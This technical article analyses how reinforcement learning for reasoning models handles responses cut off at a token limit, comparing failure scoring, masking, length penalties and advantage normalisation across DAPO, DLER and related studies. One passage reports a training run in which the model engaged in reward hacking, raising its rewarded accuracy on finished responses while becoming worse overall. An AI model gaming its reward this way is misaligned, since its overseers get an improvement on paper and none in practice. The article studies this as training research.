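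A penalty of −1 lowers the baseline, which can lead the update to make wrong answers more likely. In the group of eight, their advantage is already 0 rather than negative. If one of the right responses had also hit the limit, the baseline would have been −0.25 and each wrong answer would have had an advantage of +0.25. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) reports this problem with penalties for overlong responses, and clips the advantages so that a wrong answer never gets a positive one.

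### What bootstrapping leaves untrained

A real value function would give the three cut-off responses different values instead of 0.5 each. Suppose it gives 0.9 to the one that stopped at 180 + 24, 0.5 to another and 0.1 to a third that was repeating itself. The average is unchanged, so the finished responses keep their advantages, but the cut-off ones now get +0.3375, −0.0625 and −0.4625. The update now favours the promising prefix over the repetitive one, which it can't do when all cut-off responses get the same fixed value.

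How good this credit is depends on the value function, so it helps to start with a perfect one. Let $R_\infty$ be the reward a response would have earned with no limit, and $L$ the limit. The gradient for the unlimited task covers every token of the full response:

$$\nabla J_\infty = \mathbb{E}\left[R_\infty \sum_{t \le L} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[R_\infty \sum_{t > L} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

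The first sum covers the tokens the model wrote before the limit. Given that text, the average of $R_\infty$ is by definition $V(s_{L+1})$, the value of the state at the limit, so the trainer can replace $R_\infty$ with $V(s_{L+1})$ without changing the expectation. These tokens then get the same credit on average as if every response had run to its end.

The second sum covers the tokens after the limit, and bootstrapping drops it entirely. In the example, suppose the model reaches 180 + 24 with probability $a$, succeeds from there with probability $q = 0.9$, and fails whenever it takes another route. Its success rate without a limit is $aq$, and the gradient is

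$$\nabla(aq) = q\,\nabla a + a\,\nabla q$$

Bootstrapping supplies $q\nabla a$, which trains the model to reach the sum, but not to add the numbers, state the result or stop. The model can get better at those steps only by learning from other responses that finish.

*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the missing term for robots that learn from failed attempts. The paper calls it the remaining conditional credit and shows that it equals the gradient of the success probability from a fixed history onwards, which is how much the chance of success from that point would change if the model got slightly better at continuing. Dropping the later actions of a failed attempt is harmless, on average, when this term is zero, for example because failure is already certain, or because the outcome is still uncertain but no longer depends on what the robot does.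 Neither applies to a response cut off one addition before the answer, since it could still succeed and its success depends on what the model writes next.

Reweighting can't recover the missing term either, because it requires every token to have some chance of being included in the update, and tokens past a hard limit have none. *PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) can use reweighting because it generates complete responses, then saves computation by updating on only a randomly chosen prefix of each. To avoid biasing the update, it divides each token's contribution by the probability of keeping that token, so a token kept a quarter of the time counts four times as much when it is kept.

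Failure scoring doesn't train the tokens beyond the limit either, but this doesn't matter for the limited task, where those tokens can never earn a reward. It is a problem only when the goal is success at a longer limit, and it is less clear how much it hurts performance in practice. Li and colleagues trained for 310 steps with about half of every batch unfinished, and their model still did slightly better at a 12,288-token limit than one trained with failure scoring.

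### What the standard deviation and small groups change

With right-or-wrong rewards, neither GRPO's division by the standard deviation nor a group as small as eight changes $c$. The advantages of the responses that set the baseline always add up to zero. If a right response gets $B$ on average and a wrong or cut-off one gets $-A$, then under failure scoring $p\bar r B = (1 - p\bar r)A$. Masking the cut-off responses afterwards gives an expected update of

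$$B\,\nabla(p\bar r) - A\,\nabla(p - p\bar r) = (A+B)\left[\nabla(p\bar r) - p\bar r\,\nabla p\right]$$

which is the earlier result times a positive number. The same argument, applied to the finished responses alone, keeps $c$ at 0 for masking before the baseline. A third reward value, such as 0.5 or −1, breaks the argument, and dividing by the standard deviation can then shift $c$ in a small group.

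What the division does change is how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the GRPO update from a group of $G$ responses with $k$ right ones is

$$\sigma\,(\bar u_{\text{right}} - \bar u_{\text{wrong}}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of $u$ over the right or the wrong responses. Without the division, the factor in front is $\sigma^2$. A group of eight with a single right response therefore counts for 66% as much as an evenly split one with the division, and 44% without it. Under failure scoring, the "wrong" responses include the cut-off ones, which in the earlier example make up three of the five that the update moves away from.

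Davis and Recht show that, in a large group, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards amounts to maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt{J}$ for each prompt instead of $J$. This gives extra weight to prompts with a success rate near 0 or 1, and they see no particular reason to prefer it. With a token limit and failure scoring, the success rate is $p\bar r$. A prompt that the model always gets right when it finishes, but finishes only one time in twenty, therefore gets the same extra weight as one that it always finishes but gets right one time in twenty. If the trainer masks truncated outputs before computing the baseline, the first prompt's remaining outputs are all correct, so it contributes nothing to the gradient.

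A short limit makes low success rates common, which can destabilise training. If only one response in a group of 16 is right, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. *TRiMS* (2026), a method for shortening reasoning, replaces the group's standard deviation with that of the whole batch so that such groups don't dominate. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar change. In its experiments, the variance of the advantages rose from 0.29 at a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.40 at 4,000. With group-level scaling, accuracy kept falling as responses got shorter, but with batch-level scaling it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended up around 3% better at a similar length. *DLER* also offers a proof that group-level scaling biases the advantages, but the experiment is a better argument for batch-level scaling because the proof assumes normally distributed rewards and counts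 any rescaling as bias.

GRPO as originally published also averages the loss over each response's own tokens. Cut-off responses are the longest, so each of their tokens gets the least weight in the gradient. *DAPO* and He et al. instead average over all the tokens in the batch, which is closer to the assumption in the derivation.

Small groups give a noisy baseline. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that, among groups with both right and wrong responses, the baseline on a hard prompt tends to be too high when the group has two to eight members. A mixed group of eight has a success rate of at least 1/8, or 12.5%, so if the true rate is 9%, every group that contributes to the update overestimates it. This result applies only to the groups left after discarding the uniform ones. But Bay and Yearick show that, averaged over all groups, subtracting the group mean gives the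 same update as an unbiased baseline, scaled by $(G-1)/G$, or 7/8 for a group of eight.

Masking cut-off responses before computing the baseline shrinks groups that are already small. Suppose the model finishes 10% of its responses to a prompt and gets 90% of those right ($p = 0.1$, $\bar r = 0.9$). Under failure scoring, 47% of groups of eight contain no right response and so produce no update. Under masking, a group needs both a right and a wrong finished response to produce an update. Only 1% of all responses are finished and wrong, so 96% of groups produce none. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that failed this way. A large share of its responses were long for good reason and hit the limit. Masking removed them, and the few left in each group usually had the same reward. The reward plateaued, and the cause was not visible in the loss.

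## Scoring a cut-off response as a failure

Failure scoring is older than reasoning models and began as a way to make outputs easier for human judges to compare. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. A reward model, which is a network that learns to predict which continuation people will prefer, supplied the reward. Every continuation was 24 tokens long, so most would have stopped mid-sentence. The researchers therefore looked for a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 and dropped whatever followed it. During reinforcement learning, a continuation with no full stop in that range got a fixed reward of −1. Summaries got the same penalty if they had no line break between tokens 55 and 75.

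Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reconstructs the procedure from OpenAI's code. The sampler always generated the full number of tokens, even if the model produced an end-of-sequence token earlier. The program then shortened the text, ran the reward model on the result, and replaced the score with −1 if the full stop was missing. People compared only continuations that had passed this check, so the reward model had no training examples of continuations that failed it.

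Later work checked for an end-of-sequence token instead of a full stop. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, with a limit of 53 tokens. They gave −1 to any summary without an end-of-sequence token, and they suspect that OpenAI did the same, because its released model always finished in time. The penalty keeps summaries short. It also replaces the reward model's score for a cut-off summary, which would be meaningless because the model learned to score summaries only at the end-of-sequence token. In one example, the model gave −1.83 at the last word, 0.24 at the question mark after it and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token. *REBEL* (2024), a method for training on preferences, also gives a small constant reward to summaries that exceed the limit.

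The further a fixed penalty is below the average score of finished responses, the harder it pushes the model to finish. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that the original model's continuations had a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A penalty of −1 was therefore only one standard deviation below average, and the worst finished continuations scored even lower. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model gave a human-written summary −1.66 and a summary from a model trained on such examples −3.42, both lower than the −1 that a summary that never ended would have received. The value of −1 is a convention, so a trainer who uses it with a new reward model should first check what ordinary finished responses score.

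The penalty also requires that some responses finish, because if every response gets −1, the model learns nothing from the penalty. This can happen because many programs also use the end-of-sequence token to pad short examples in a batch. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns to end its text, and Huang and colleagues warn that such a model often keeps generating without stopping.

### When a missing answer is simply wrong

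Reasoning training needs no special rule to score a cut-off response as a failure, because the reward depends on a correct final answer and a cut-off response usually has none. *DAPO* gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, while He and colleagues use 1 and 0. The two scales are equivalent under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Either way, an unfinished response with no correct answer gets the same reward as a finished response with a wrong one.

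The exception is a response that already contains the right answer when it hits the limit. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL* describes a "stop properly" penalty that covers this case. ProRLv2 is a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, and NeMo RL is the training library that implements it. The penalty multiplies the reward of each cut-off response by a coefficient between 0 and 1. A coefficient of 1 leaves the reward unchanged, and 0, the value in the example configuration, removes it entirely. If wrong answers score 0, a response with no answer scores 0 whatever the coefficient, so the penalty only affects responses that would otherwise have received a reward.

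Multiplying the reward is risky with *DAPO*'s reward scale. A cut-off response with no answer starts at −1, and multiplying by 0 raises its reward to 0, which is higher than the reward for a finished wrong answer. The "stop properly" penalty would then encourage the model to keep writing until it is cut off.

### The first hundred steps

The run that He and colleagues describe shows what a model first learns from failure scoring. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. With a 32K-token limit, it used an average of about 12,500 tokens per response on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition. Training limited responses to 8K tokens, so many of the model's usual attempts at hard problems could not finish.

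The model could increase its reward fastest by writing shorter responses, so the early gains came mostly from fewer cut-off responses. The rise in reward over the first 100 steps or so was therefore weak evidence that the model was reasoning better.

The shortening caused no lasting loss of accuracy. When He and colleagues tested the model with a 32K limit at the end of the 8K stage, its accuracy on AIME 2024 was roughly what it had been at the start, and its responses averaged 5,400 tokens instead of 12,500. Both length and accuracy went up again when they later raised the training limit.

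### Choosing a short limit on purpose

If failure scoring makes responses shorter without making them worse, a low token limit could be a simple way to train a concise model. Earlier attempts often reduced accuracy, so other researchers designed more elaborate length penalties. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty did not cause the lost accuracy. Their recipe, DLER, gives a reward of 0 to any response over 4,000 tokens and changes how the trainer uses the rewards. They applied it to the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the model family that He et al. used, with 16 responses per prompt.

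One change is the batch-level scaling of advantages described earlier. Liu and colleagues justify it partly by showing that the variance of the advantages before training rose as the token limit fell, from 0.29 at 16,000 tokens to 0.30 at 12,000, 0.32 at 8,000 and 0.40 at 4,000. They read this as a sign that tight limits make training unstable.

A less alarming explanation is that the variance fell because fewer prompts had mixed rewards. GRPO's scaling gives advantages a variance of 1 in a group with mixed rewards and 0 in a group where all rewards are equal, so the average variance over prompts is the share of prompts with mixed rewards. The figure of 0.40 probably does refer to scaled advantages, because rewards of 0 and 1 can't have a variance above about 0.27 in a group of 16. If so, the model could learn from 40% of prompts at 4,000 tokens and 29% at 16,000, presumably because it got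 more of them right every time at the longer limit. Batch-level scaling may still help, but the variance figures are weaker evidence for it than the comparison of training runs.

DLER also raises PPO's upper clipping bound from 1.2 to 1.28 times a token's old probability. Clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but these tended to be words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "thus", which open a new line of reasoning or draw a conclusion. Such words usually have a low probability, and under the ordinary bound a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears. The original 7B model's wrong responses to AIME problems contained an average of 361 words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", compared with 85 in correct ones. Failure scoring is therefore likely to lower the probability of these words often, and the tighter bound limits how far correct responses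 can raise it again. With the looser bound, the variety of the model's word choices fell at first and then rose, whereas previously it had kept falling.

The last change deals with prompts from which the model learns nothing. At the start of training, all 16 responses scored 0 for nearly half the prompts, mainly because all 16 ran over the limit. Later, all 16 were correct for close to 40% of prompts. Dynamic sampling, which DLER takes from *DAPO*, discards both kinds of group and tries further prompts until the batch is full. With dynamic sampling, the average response length fell quickly at first and then climbed back towards the 4,000-token limit, whereas without it the average settled at about 2,000. Dynamic sampling can't help with a problem whose solutions all need more than 4,000 tokens, because the trainer discards that group every time.

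Liu and colleagues tested the models with a 32K-token limit. Length is the average over five maths benchmarks, and the table gives accuracy, in per cent, for three of them.

| Model | Tokens | MATH | AIME 2024 | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B before DLER | 10,499 | 84.3 | 29.8 | 44.1 |
| 1.5B after DLER | 2,466 | 87.0 | 34.4 | 48.3 |
| 7B before DLER | 7,747 | 93.6 | 55.4 | 58.2 |
| 7B after DLER | 2,405 | 94.2 | 55.6 | 60.5 |

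The smaller model's responses became 77% shorter and the larger model's 69% shorter, and accuracy rose on all five benchmarks. The models also stayed concise when the limit was removed, with the 7B version averaging 3,230 tokens on AIME. Much of the reduction came from wrong responses. On AIME problems, the original 7B model averaged 736 reasoning steps in wrong responses and 245 in correct ones. After training, it averaged 131 and 108.

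Liu and colleagues then ran the same recipe with more elaborate length penalties, including some that grow gradually with length. These gave different trade-offs between length and accuracy, but none was clearly better than the hard limit. They also use more compute, because they require generating each response in full to measure its length, while the hard limit stops generation at 4,000 tokens.

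The paper's table reports the accuracy of a single response, and the claim of unharmed accuracy holds less well when a model gets several attempts. When a problem counts as solved if any of 16 responses is right, the original 7B model solved 83.3% of AIME problems and the DLER version solved 75.2%. The DLER version needed 256 responses to reach 83.3%, but it could generate them in 85 seconds, while the original took 221 seconds to generate 16. The DLER version is therefore still faster for someone who can check many answers in parallel. However, its lower score at an equal number of responses suggests that training removed some long attempts that occasionally solved a hard problem.

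The other result is for a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, trained with a limit of 6,000 tokens. Its responses became 55% shorter, but its AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the public training data, which they consider too easy for such a model, but they did not test whether the limit was too short instead. To recover the accuracy, they merged weights by taking only the largest quarter of the changes that training had made, scaling them by 0.7, and adding them to the original model. AIME accuracy returned to 66.7%, with responses still 46% shorter than before training.

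### A penalty that begins before the limit

Failure scoring puts a cliff at the token limit. Under a limit of 20,480 tokens, a correct answer that ends on the last token earns full reward, and one that needed a single token more earns nothing. Below the limit, length makes no difference. *DAPO* replaces the cliff with a slope, which it calls soft overlong punishment. With a limit of $L$ tokens and a ramp of $C$ tokens before it, a response of $|y|$ tokens has this added to its reward:

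$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L - C \\[2pt] \dfrac{(L-C) - |y|}{C} & L - C < |y| \le L \\[2pt] -1 & |y| > L \end{cases}$$

*DAPO* increases its length penalty over 4,096 tokens, from 16,384 to the limit of 20,480. A correct response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through that range, so its penalty is (16,384 − 18,432)/4,096 = −0.5 and it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A wrong response of that length scores −1.5, and a response that reaches the limit with no answer scores −2.

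Soft overlong punishment gives a cut-off response −2, whereas plain failure scoring would give it −1. On a scale where right is 1 and wrong is 0, the −2 becomes −0.5. In the earlier group of eight, where 60% of finished responses were right, this harsher score raises the push to finish from $c = 1$ to about 1.8, assuming that the finished responses all stayed below the ramp.

A correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one under these rewards, because even at the end of the ramp it scores 0, while a short wrong answer scores −1. If a trainer uses the same formula in a program that scores wrong answers as 0, a correct answer at the limit ties with a short wrong one. Halving the length penalty restores the original balance. NeMo RL also offers *DAPO*'s ramp, but NVIDIA warns that the ramp has no effect while the "stop properly" coefficient is set, because the program applies that coefficient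 and skips the rest of the reward shaping.

When *DAPO* added soft overlong punishment to its training of Qwen2.5-32B in 2025, the AIME 2024 score rose from 38 to 41, or about one more of the competition's 30 problems solved on average. This gain wasn't measured against failure scoring, because an earlier step in the same sequence had introduced overlong filtering. The paper doesn't make clear whether the filter stayed on after the penalty was added. If it did, the penalty could only have worked through responses that were long enough to be penalized but finished before the token limit.

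### Why loss averaging changes the penalty

How strongly training penalizes a cut-off response depends on more than its reward. The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response, which has the same effect as dividing the response's advantage by its length. If a wrong answer of 1,024 tokens and a cut-off response of 8,192 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token of the cut-off response is penalized one-eighth as much as each token of the wrong answer.

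Among responses with the same negative advantage, longer ones get a weaker penalty, so a response that runs to the limit gets the weakest. A model that is unlikely to find the answer is therefore penalized less for writing until the limit than for giving a short wrong answer, although both score 0. Averaging the loss over all the tokens in the batch removes this incentive to keep writing.

*DAPO* reports that very long responses often contained gibberish or repeated words, and that per-response averaging didn't penalise these enough, so response length grew in an unhealthy way. Switching to batch-wide averaging raised the AIME score only from 41 to 42, but length then grew more steadily. NVIDIA's ProRLv2 recipe also averages over all tokens.

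PPO can weaken the penalty further, because $\lambda$ in its advantage estimate reduces the final reward's effect on earlier tokens. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a common choice, a token 100 places from the end gets less than 1% of the difference between the reward and the critic's last prediction. In a 53-token summary, some of the penalty still reaches the first token. In an 8,192-token response, nearly all of it falls on the last hundred or so tokens, unless the critic learns to predict the failure earlier.

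Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this does to the average loss. If $R$ is the final surprise and $T$ the length, the loss is roughly proportional to

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

With $R = -0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, this is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.0005 for one of 20,000. They conclude that PPO favours longer responses whenever the reward is negative. To test this, they trained a 1.5B model on four olympiad problems it could never solve, with a reward of −0.5 for every response and a limit of 20,000 tokens. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. This correlation is partly a result of the formula, since dividing by a larger $T$ makes the loss smaller whatever causes the growth. But the responses did get longer, and the model received no higher reward for finishing.

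Fatemi and colleagues also argue that GRPO's effect on length depends on how a failed response ended. If a response with a negative advantage ends with an end-of-sequence token, the update makes that token less likely, which tends to lengthen later responses. A cut-off response has no such token, so penalising it makes its continuation less likely and stopping relatively more likely, which tends to shorten later responses. This shortening effect fits the steep early drop in truncation that He and colleagues saw.

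### Does sound reasoning deserve the penalty?

*DAPO* objects that scoring a cut-off response as a failure can punish a sound reasoning process "solely due to its excessive length", and that this may confuse the model about which reasoning is valid. The response that stopped at 180 + 24 is an example of sound reasoning punished this way.

But the model never learns from the cut-off response alone. In the group with four correct answers, three wrong ones and one cut-off response, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and the cut-off response has −1. If every token counts equally, a good step that appears in all five of these responses gets a total of +3. The steps with a negative total are mostly those that appear only in failed responses, such as the approach the model tried first and then dropped.

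If an API cuts off users' responses at the same 8,192-token limit as in training, it's also fair to penalize a response that ran out of tokens because it spent too many on a wrong approach. A user would have received half a solution and no answer. *DAPO* calls the penalty "reward noise", but that description fits only if the model will have a higher token limit in use than it had in training.

The damage has been smaller than the objection suggests. He and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both trained smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 with limits much shorter than 32K tokens, and the models kept their accuracy when tested at 32K. One reason may be that many of the punished responses would have been wrong anyway. Fatemi and colleagues found that the 7B model's correct responses to AIME problems averaged about 7,000 tokens and its incorrect ones 14,600, so a limit cuts off more incorrect responses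 than correct ones. This gap doesn't prove that length causes errors, since hard problems, which account for part of it, produce responses that are both longer and more often wrong.

These models could also shorten their responses by more than half without performing worse. *DAPO* started with a base model that hadn't yet learned to reason at length, and its responses grew longer during training as it picked up habits such as checking its earlier steps. A penalty on long responses works against that growth. Neither He et al. nor *DAPO* tried the other's starting point, so their disagreement may come from the models they trained. Scoring cut-off responses as failures is riskiest when a model still needs to learn longer reasoning than the training limit allows and will have a higher limit when people use it.

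## Leaving cut-off responses out of the update

A trainer who doesn't know how a cut-off response would have ended can mask it, so that the model learns only from its other attempts at the problem. Masking needs no critic and no extra generation, so it takes the least compute of the alternatives to scoring cut-off responses as failures.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches the mask as a standard part of DAPO. For a group of $G$ responses, its loss is

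$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{G} m_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} m_i\, |y_i|}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if response $i$ has an end-of-sequence token and 0 if it doesn't, $\ell_{i,t}$ is the clipped PPO term for token $t$, and $|y_i|$ is the length of the response. The mask appears in the denominator too, so the loss is an average over finished tokens only. A program that instead sets the advantages of cut-off responses to 0 may still count their tokens in the average. With five finished responses of 2,000 tokens and three cut-off ones of 8,192, the formula above gives each finished token about 3.5 times as much weight as that program does. Optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each step by the size of recent gradients, hide much of this difference, but not when the truncation rate changes quickly.

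### The six points in DAPO

The best-known evidence for masking is a single comparison in *DAPO*. Plain GRPO brought the base model Qwen2.5-32B to 30% on AIME 2024, and adding overlong filtering raised the score to 36%, or nearly two more of the 30 problems. Of the paper's other changes, only dynamic sampling added more, at 8 points. The filter also made training noticeably more stable. Each score is an average over 32 attempts at every problem, which removes most of the luck in sampling answers, but with only one score for each setting, the differences could still reflect luck in training.

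The finished system didn't use the filter. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for running DAPO in the library it was built on, most of the paper's experiments ran without overlong filtering, "including the best-performant one". The stated reason is that the filter "somehow" overlaps with the soft length penalty. Yuxuan Tong and Guangming Sheng, two of DAPO's authors, wrote this implementation and ran its experiments. They left the filter out of the library, and their rerun scored 52%, slightly above the 50% in the paper.

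DAPO later gained 3 points from the soft length penalty. If the penalty replaced the filter, as the documentation suggests, this step would be the closest thing in DAPO to a direct comparison of masking and a penalty, and the penalty scored higher. Masking had earlier added 6 points to a plain GRPO run with several other faults, but that doesn't show that a well-tuned run needs it.

### One run with three treatments

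He and colleagues tested masking on its own. They had noticed their model raising its reward by writing shorter responses, and they hoped masking would lead it to improve its accuracy instead. They compared three ways of treating cut-off responses: scoring them as failures, masking them before computing the baseline, and masking them after. Each run started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used a limit of 8K tokens, 256 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt.

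| Treatment | Truncation rate | Accuracy of finished responses | Overall training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure scoring | Fell fastest | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Masking after the baseline | Fell more slowly | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Masking before the baseline | Rose | Rose | Fell |

When He and colleagues masked cut-off responses before computing the baseline, the model's accuracy on finished responses rose, but the model got worse overall. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its responses and gets 70% of those right, so that it solves 42 problems in 100. If it later finishes only 40% but gets 90% of those right, it solves 36, even though its accuracy on finished responses has risen by 20 points. They call this a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model improves the quantity being rewarded without getting better at the task.

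The earlier derivation explains why nothing held the truncation rate down, since this mask neither rewards nor penalises finishing. That alone wouldn't make the rate climb steadily, so something else must have favoured running out of tokens. Longer attempts may have been more accurate when they did finish, or the model may have learned to finish only when it was likely to be right. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

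All three models had the same accuracy on AIME 2024 with a 32K limit, where few responses are cut off. If the mask had improved the model's reasoning, the benefit should have appeared there. He and colleagues suggest that masking before the baseline may have held its model back by shrinking the effective batch, as more and more responses were left out of the update. If so, the smaller batch is a drawback of the mask itself.

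The same result counts against *DAPO*'s argument about noise. If giving unfinished responses a zero had badly disrupted training by penalizing valid reasoning, the masked models should have been more accurate at 32K. They weren't, and the model trained with failure scoring reached the same accuracy with fewer tokens, so He and colleagues used no mask in their final recipe. The noise might still harm a base model more than it harmed the model they started from.

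### Unfinished reasoning or endless repetition

Scoring a cut-off response as a failure is an unfair penalty if the response was one addition away from the answer, but not if it had been repeating the same paragraph for 5,000 tokens. How much masking can help should therefore depend on which kind of response it removes.

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind DLER, trained the base model of Qwen3-8B and a version already trained to follow instructions, each with and without the mask. For the base model, they compared limits of 8K, 16K and 20K tokens. Masking helped substantially at 8K, but most of the benefit was gone at 20K.

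To find out why, they wrote a program that searches backwards from the cut-off point for repeated text and labels a response as unable to stop if the repetition passes a threshold. Such responses made up a larger share of the cut-off responses at 20K than at 8K, where more were still reasoning when they ran out of tokens. Masking therefore protects a good deal of sensible reasoning from being penalized at 8K, but mostly protects repetitive responses at 20K.

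*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) supports this conclusion. It tested versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with limits of 32K and then 64K tokens. The truncation rates hardly changed, so most responses that were unfinished at 32K were still unfinished at 64K. Scoring such a response as a failure at 32K is therefore usually correct, even if the model will have 64K tokens when deployed. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also reports that masking helped in early training stages with short limits, while scoring cut-off responses as failures worked better at 32K.

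Masking's effect on response length is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues found that the masked model wrote longer responses than the unmasked one at 20K, as expected after removing a penalty on length, but shorter ones at 8K. They reason that the mask filters out long responses and so encourages concise ones, but leaving a response out of the update doesn't discourage it. At the same 8K limit, He and colleagues saw the opposite, with both masks keeping responses longer. The two groups started from different models, and responses in Liu and colleagues' unmasked 8K run may have grown long for some other reason, but neither study establishes the cause.

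Some of the repetitive responses were correct. A weak model would sometimes state the right answer and then keep writing until it hit the limit. The checker found the answer and gave a reward of 1, so training without a mask taught the model that it didn't need to stop. This is a good reason to mask, but it differs from the reason in *DAPO* because the mask here withholds a reward that the response shouldn't have had. NVIDIA's "stop properly" penalty fixes the same problem by reducing the reward.

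Liu and colleagues also take their results as a sign that masking helps a model learn when to stop. When they trained the instruction-following model without a mask, the share of cut-off responses that were endless repetition rose over time. With the mask, it fell and stayed low. Their explanation is possible if the unmasked run was rewarding correct answers that never ended. But they measured repetition only as a share of cut-off responses. Suppose 20 responses hit the limit and 10 of them are loops. If a mask leads 30 more ordinary responses to hit the limit, the share of loops falls from 50% to 20%, although the number of loops hasn't changed. Measuring loops as a share of all responses would be a better test.

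They left the mask out of their own recipe, Lite PPO, arguing that filtering restricts a small model's ability to write long, complex solutions. Lite PPO combines a group-level mean with a batch-level standard deviation and averages the loss over all tokens. It beat GRPO and DAPO on base models, but the methods differ in several ways, so this is weak evidence about masking in particular. Leaving the mask out is also a slightly odd choice, since their standard limit was 8K, where masking had done better in their own comparison.

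### Masking only the promising ones

A trainer could try to protect unfinished reasoning and still penalise loops. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* proposes a conditional mask for coding models, which sets a response's advantage to 0 only if it meets four conditions:

- It reached the maximum length.
- Its answer is correct or incomplete, as opposed to wrong.
- Its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 tokens before them.
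- A random draw selects it, with probability $\rho$.

All other cut-off responses keep their ordinary advantage, which is usually negative. The baseline still includes all the responses, so this is a form of masking applied after the baseline is computed.

The researchers compared no masking, full masking and conditional masking at several rates. With full masking, accuracy rose quickly and then fell. Masking fewer responses slowed the early gains but led to a higher peak. Conditional masking was more stable than no masking or full masking and ended with the highest accuracy. With more masking, the model's responses to the same problem also became more alike, and did so sooner.

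The random draw looks strange at first, because a response worth protecting would seem worth protecting every time. The push to finish gives one reason for it. If all cut-off responses meet the other conditions, the algebra used earlier for the two masks gives

$$c = 1 - \rho p$$

where $c$ is the strength of the push to finish, relative to failure scoring, and $p$ is the finish probability. When the model finishes 90% of its responses, full masking leaves $c$ at 0.1, while masking 30% of the cut-off ones leaves it at 0.73. Most of the pressure to finish survives, which fits the greater stability. It fits less well with another of the paper's findings, that responses grew about as fast with 30% masking as with full masking. Perhaps length was growing mainly for other reasons, such as the looser clipping bound that these runs also used.

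If the program compares the two blocks of 128 tokens position by position, the repetition test catches a loop only when the loop's length divides evenly into 128. The test would miss a model that keeps repeating the same 50-token sentence, because the two blocks start at different points in the sentence. Searching backwards for repeated text, as Liu and colleagues did, would catch it.

On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the full method and a 4K-token limit scored 23.3%, while a DAPO-style baseline scored 20.4%. When the researchers doubled the limit for testing, the baseline's score didn't change, but the full method's score rose to 24.0%, so that model had kept some ability to use the extra tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the full method gained 1.0 point from the longer limit, and its baseline gained 0.4. The full method also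 chooses the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, so these small gains can't be attributed to the mask alone.

### The case against masking

In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze objects to leaving cut-off responses out of the update. kalomaze argues that users will see a model's rambling responses, so removing them from training means training on a different distribution from the one users will see. The model also has no reason to avoid responses that are left out of the update. kalomaze would prefer almost any alternative, including scoring cut-off responses as failures, penalizing length, or fine-tuning the model on short correct solutions before reinforcement learning begins.

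When He and colleagues masked cut-off responses before computing the baseline, the truncation rate rose and overall accuracy fell. This supports the claim that masking removes the pressure to finish within the token limit. The claim is too strong for masking after the baseline, because finished correct responses still get a positive advantage even though no cut-off response gets a negative one. The truncation rate still fell with this method.

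kalomaze is especially critical of masking after the baseline, because the baseline includes responses that the update then ignores. That does look inconsistent. But counting those responses as 0 lowers the baseline, and the lower baseline is what gives finishing an advantage. The tidier version, which leaves them out of both steps, is the one that failed. Someone who has decided to mask should choose the version that kalomaze finds harder to defend.

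The blog post's argument about the length penalty is stronger. verl's documentation treats the filter and the penalty as overlapping, but only the penalty discourages long responses. kalomaze concedes that combining them might work if the penalty shortens responses enough that the filter rarely applies. But many public implementations use the filter without the penalty.

How much the mismatch between training and use matters depends on users' token limit. If it's the same as in training, masking removes outcomes that users will get, and kalomaze is right. If it's much higher, scoring cut-off responses as failures doesn't match what users experience either.

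kalomaze also expects masking to make models worse at hard problems, since these need the longest reasoning and so lose the most responses. But most of the lost responses contain no answer, and failure scoring would only have made them less likely. The equal scores at 32K count against the prediction too, because AIME problems are hard and the masked models did no worse on them.

### What happened at Open-R1

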